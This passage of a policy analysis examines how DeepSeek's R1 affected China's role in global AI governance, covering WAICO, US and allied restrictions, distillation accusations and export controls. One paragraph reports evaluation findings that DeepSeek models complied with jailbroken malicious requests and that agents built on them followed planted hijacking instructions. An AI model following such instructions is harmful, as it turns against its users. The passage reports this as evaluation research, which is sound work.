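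If these countries had mostly been working with China before January 2025, their signatures are weak evidence that DeepSeek won them over. One sign of earlier cooperation is attendance at the first meeting of China and Zambia's Group of Friends at the UN, in December 2024. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* reports that more than 80 other countries came, and names nine of them. Five of the nine (Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia) later signed the WAICO agreement. Counting the two co-chairs, seven of WAICO's 29 founders had taken part in the group.

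This understates the overlap, because many of the remaining 22 were probably among the countries China Daily did not name. But the meeting was so large that overlap alone proves little. It drew over 40% of the UN's members, including the United States, France and Britain, so about 12 of 29 countries picked at random would have been there.

Older and more selective ties are more informative. These include ties through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc centred on China, Russia and Central Asia.

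| Tie to China before R1 | WAICO founders, apart from China |
|---|---|
| Co-chair or named participant at the Group of Friends' first meeting | Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Zambia |
| BRICS member | Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation member | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |

Twelve of the 28 appear at least once. The other 16 include Cambodia, Laos, Cuba and Venezuela, which already had established ties with Beijing. By China's count, every founder except Brazil had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad, although about 150 countries have. Very few of the 28 governments, if any, appear to have kept their distance from China before R1 was released.

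Earlier ties did not guarantee a signature either. India belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation but did not join. Egypt, a BRICS member that attended the Group of Friends' first meeting, was not among the founders, and neither were Nigeria, Bangladesh or Mexico. Attending that 2024 meeting in New York required almost nothing of a government, while joining WAICO means signing a treaty. Even if every WAICO member attended the meeting, more than 40 of the countries there had not joined by November 2026.

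The founders' statements also suggest several motives. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told reporters that his country had its own language models and wanted to promote them abroad through WAICO. Indonesia stressed fair transfer of technology. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office. The best evidence for the Chinese models' appeal comes from Cambodia, whose prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for developing countries to have broader access to advanced models and computing power. Guterres praised China's open-source models as valuable for the world, but he does not represent a country that could join WAICO.

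Kimi K3 cannot have persuaded WAICO's founders to join, because Moonshot unveiled it on 17 July, the day after they signed. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's open releases suit Xi's message, though they may not have been designed to. The models make his offer easier to believe. But China first proposed WAICO after R1 came out, so there are no refusals from before R1 to compare with the signatures of 2026.

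### Pax Silica and the countries in both camps

The United States has a rival offer in Pax Silica, a coalition it launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Starr counted 24 members in July 2026, mostly rich allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain, but also India, Argentina, Chile and the Philippines. So Washington also has supporters in the Global South, including its most populous country.

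A government might reasonably want to join both Pax Silica, an American initiative that is mainly about who makes and supplies the technology, and WAICO, which is about access and rules. Kazakhstan has joined both, and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica.

Belonging to both camps may become harder. By August 2026 Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not do so, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Staying in WAICO under that kind of pressure would be much better evidence of Chinese leverage than joining when membership had no downside.

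### Do Chinese rules follow Chinese models?

Wong and Fedasiuk, both of the American Enterprise Institute, think Chinese rules could spread by three routes. One is technical standards bodies, to which Chinese authorities submitted 505 proposals in 2025. Another is regional agreements, such as China's plans with Southeast Asian countries for an AI safety network and a joint programme modelled on China's domestic "AI Plus" strategy. They consider the third route, infrastructure, the most important. Chinese firms have invested in or contracted for over $22 billion of digital projects in 106 countries since 2017. A government with Huawei equipment in its data centres and Chinese consultants in its ministries may copy Chinese regulations for convenience.

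Chinese companies would then already meet the rules, while American companies would have to build a censored version of their models for each such market, accept the reputational damage of complying, or leave.

This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether China's many standards proposals show skill or an effort to maximise numbers, and a proposal may never be adopted. Their best examples are announcements of joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, two of China's closest partners. Influence through infrastructure also began years before DeepSeek and depends on equipment that is hard to replace, so it is a poor guide to what free model weights can achieve.

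Basu agrees about China's aims but is more sceptical about its success. He found in May 2026 that developing countries used Chinese AI products selectively and attended Chinese seminars without explicitly endorsing China's diplomatic push or backing the institutions Beijing proposed. Many were willing to consider China's state-centred approach but also saw value in human-rights safeguards. He expected them to keep dealing with China, Europe and the United States at once, much as they had during a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy over the internet.

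Two months later, 28 governments backed one of those institutions, WAICO, which has since grown to 38 members. That part of Basu's finding is now out of date. A treaty that other states sign gives China more leverage in AI governance.

The rest of Basu's finding has held up better. The founders endorsed aims that almost any government could accept, and several described the organisation as a source of technology or a market for their own. On this evidence, none of them has rewritten a law at WAICO's request. Basu also predicted that China would use WAICO to build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. If members start to vote together at the UN on questions that used to divide them, his scepticism will look much weaker.

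### The human-rights objection

More fundamentally, Basu objects that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control rather than protect individual liberty. He warns that a Chinese model might suppress material about the right to protest for users anywhere, and that training and infrastructure projects could help normalize such control.

China answered by appealing to sovereignty in a July 2026 position paper, which said that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and that each has the right to choose its own path in developing AI. Wang Ruomeng likewise said China encourages countries to build AI systems that suit their own cultures and needs. Open weights give this position some substance, because a government that dislikes a Chinese model's politics can retrain it, as the company Perplexity did, but cannot do the same with a closed American model.

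This is a fair reply to the charge that China imposes its values on other states, but it does not help citizens whose own governments want the censorship. The Action Plan promises to protect privacy, reduce bias and safeguard the digital rights of women and children, but the words "human rights" and "freedom of expression" do not appear in its 13 points. Their absence may be part of the reason some governments signed in Shanghai.

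## Did DeepSeek make the United States and its allies less willing to work with China?

Most of the states that signed in Shanghai were on good terms with Beijing before R1. If DeepSeek hurt China's position, the harm should appear in China's relations with the United States and its allies, which have the strongest models and control most of the supply of advanced chips. Several of these countries restricted DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, and people who think the company reduced China's influence usually cite those restrictions first.

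### What Washington did after R1

According to Hurel's *DeepSeek*, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, had said by the end of January 2025 that the National Security Council was looking into DeepSeek. State governors acted faster. Texas banned DeepSeek from official devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia did the same within two weeks.

Members of Congress proposed much more than they passed. On 29 January 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill to ban trade with China in AI technology. The bill could have made downloading R1's weights a crime, but it went no further that year. A House bill introduced in February to bar DeepSeek from all federal devices had not become law by the end of 2025 either. However, the annual defence act, which President Trump signed that December, requires the Pentagon to keep AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer off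 its systems. Because the act covers the AI itself, it appears to apply to downloaded weights as well as the app.

The harshest official account came from the House Select Committee on China, which published a bipartisan report on 16 April 2025. The committee's announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), called DeepSeek a serious national security threat. The committee accused the company of covertly passing Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party, slanting its answers to fit party propaganda and training its model on unlawfully obtained material. It also demanded answers from Nvidia about DeepSeek's chips. According to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*, the committee recommended expanding export controls, enforcing them better and preparing for "strategic surprise" in advanced AI.

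New chip restrictions arrived the same week, as Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) noted. They covered the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The committee's report cannot have caused them, since the government had already told Nvidia about the new licence requirement on 9 April. R1 may well have contributed to them. Bloomberg reported in late January that Trump's officials were discussing limits on the H20, though the Biden administration had considered such limits too.

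Trump's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025, three days before China's own plan. Its section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies says Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and directs the State and Commerce departments to promote American approaches instead. This is the most direct official statement that Washington wants China to have less say over AI rules. But American officials had been complaining about Chinese facial-recognition standards at the UN's telecommunications agency since about 2019, so the worry predates R1 by several years. DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in another part of the plan, which encourages American companies to release open-weight models.

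### Testing the models

The plan also required the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American AI safety institute, to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

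The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Its most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

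Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented these findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That sounds like a sales pitch, and CAISI's later work is more balanced. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published in May, put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the American frontier. But it also found the model cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, overturning CAISI's earlier finding on cost in less than a year.

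In July 2026 the American and British governments jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. It scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. This result should ease some of the alarm in Washington. At least for cyberattacks, it also weakens the argument that Chinese AI is already too powerful to leave out of any agreement.

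CAISI did not need DeepSeek's help to test V4, because it could run the published weights on rented chips. Open weights make Chinese models easier to inspect than closed ones, but they also let the US government learn a good deal about Chinese AI without the Chinese government's cooperation.

### The distillation accusations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have trained its model on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its outputs to train competing models. DeepSeek later told the referees of the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, though its base model had been trained on web pages that may have contained AI-generated text. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of them to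 DeepSeek.

The dispute became one between governments on 22 July 2026, when Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's outputs. Researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time for distillation, and others credited K3 to Moonshot's own technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company wants to sell to China, thought America should embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it.

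Beijing rejected the charge and said China had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

The NSA, CISA and FBI widened the accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies. The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, and that DeepSeek had used it to train both V3 and R1, "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they are right, R1 is much weaker evidence that China can reach the frontier cheaply on its own.

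China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the claims were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the claims, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li add that the agencies published no evidence, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models. The ministry is right that distillation is widely used, but this does not answer the charge that Chinese companies used disguised accounts to get around access limits.

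### Has American policy hardened overall?

The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip export controls since DeepSeek released R1. The controls began in October 2022, so R1 did not cause them. Washington reversed its restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, three months after imposing it. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 is more powerful than the chips that the 2022 rules blocked, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

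DeepSeek is not on the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist, which stops American companies from supplying a firm without a licence. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Ferra.ru's *США отложили внесение китайского ИИ DeepSeek в чёрный список* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the list had not been updated since October 2025, the longest gap in a decade. Chinese experts called the delay a positive signal in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

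Twelve days after the distillation advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he left chip controls out of the talks. Trump and Xi agreed to the alert system at the White House later that month, although Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might endanger the American lead.

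In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a wider dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

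The leaders met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements. Even if the agreement holds, it has a precedent from before R1, because Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

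Washington tightened chip rules before and after the Shenzhen meeting. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes, and required licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A week later it blacklisted the Singaporean company Megaspeed and six others in Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a significant risk of chips reaching unauthorised users, but did not say that any had.

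R1 clearly made American politicians more willing to restrict Chinese AI products, and it gave supporters of export controls a new argument. This hardening is clearest in Congress, government purchasing and the treatment of Chinese AI companies. The administration still sold China better chips and negotiated with it about AI, and direct talks between the two governments were more active in late 2026 than when R1 came out. American opposition to global governance is a poor measure of DeepSeek's effect, because Kratsios directed it at international bodies in general.

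Chinese companies have grown more guarded too. In July 2026 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the first such trip in seven years. They met officials and scholars, but some of China's leading technology companies would not see them. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, called this "itself a data point". Analysts told Razdan that Beijing was becoming more selective about AI diplomacy. The companies also had their own reasons for caution, because the commission's findings could support new restrictions on them. Chinese regulators had also discouraged domestic firms from buying Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington allowed its sale to China again.

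### What the allies restricted

The first foreign measures against DeepSeek, in Australia, South Korea and Italy, differed in legal basis and scope, though Hurel describes them as bans from local app stores.

| Government | Ground | What it restricts | Does it reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | EU data-protection law | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data | No |
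| Taiwan, January–February 2025 | Information-security rules for public bodies | Use of DeepSeek by government agencies and critical infrastructure | Unclear |
| Australia, February 2025 | Mandatory government security direction | DeepSeek products, apps and web services on federal systems | Possibly, on those systems |
| South Korea, February 2025 | Privacy law | New downloads of the app | No |
| Berlin, June 2025 | EU law on illegal online content, because of data transfers to China | The app in Apple's and Google's German stores | No |
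| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Cybersecurity warning and cabinet decision | DeepSeek's products and online services in public administration | No, if the model runs locally and never contacts DeepSeek |

Italy's order is open-ended. The Italian regulator rejected DeepSeek's claims that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply to it. Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app or make its data transfers lawful. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google, leaving them to decide whether to remove it. The Australian, Taiwanese and Czech measures leave private citizens free to use DeepSeek.

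South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek downloads lasted only about ten weeks. Its privacy commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April 2025. This is a small but clear case of a foreign government changing how a Chinese AI company operates.

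None of these governments cited China's role in AI governance as a reason for restricting DeepSeek. Their conduct at the Paris summit suggests that they treated the two matters separately. Italy and Australia signed the summit statement alongside China less than two weeks after restricting DeepSeek. South Korea also signed, then suspended the app four days later. Germany and the Czech Republic signed too. Taiwan is a special case because Beijing works to keep it out of international bodies, and because it had good reason to distrust Chinese software long before R1.

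### The argument among safety researchers

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI drew opposite lessons from R1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for tighter export controls in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what the industry should have expected, since the cost of a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. He also argued that companies reinvest the savings in training better models, so total demand for chips keeps rising.

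Amodei thought R1 made export controls more important. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and might arrive in 2026 or 2027. R1 had shown that China had the talent. If China also got the chips, he thought, it could match the United States and perhaps pull ahead militarily. If it did not, America and its allies might gain a lasting lead. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and stands to gain from such controls, but that does not make his argument wrong.

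Yoshua Bengio raised a different concern that same week, telling the Guardian that R1 meant a closer race, in which companies that feel their lead slipping may spend less effort on safety. Duncan Cass-Beggs argued in Paris that this danger called for international coordination. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, similarly said in Shanghai in July 2025 that no country wants AI to take control from people, so rivals could work together to prevent it, as Washington and Moscow did to prevent nuclear war.

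The physicist Max Tegmark had attacked the strategy of keeping democracies ahead in AI in October 2024, before R1. In *The Hopium Wars* he argued that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than humans, so both the winner and the loser of the race would lose control. He thought each country would do better to impose safety standards on its own companies out of self-interest. Amodei answered in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that withholding chips from autocracies gives democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully.

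Much depends on whether the lead is actually used that way, and Bengio's remarks to the Security Council in September 2026 suggest that he doubts it. CAISI also estimates the lead at eight months, far short of the commanding advantage that Amodei hoped for, though supporters of export controls can fairly blame smuggling and the sale of better chips.

Amodei now holds a version of both positions. He still opposed selling advanced chips to China in his January 2026 essay, but at the same Security Council meeting he called for narrow international agreements. These aims conflict only if Beijing makes access to chips a condition of cooperating on safety. It could have done so in September 2026, but it agreed to the alert system without a concession on chips.
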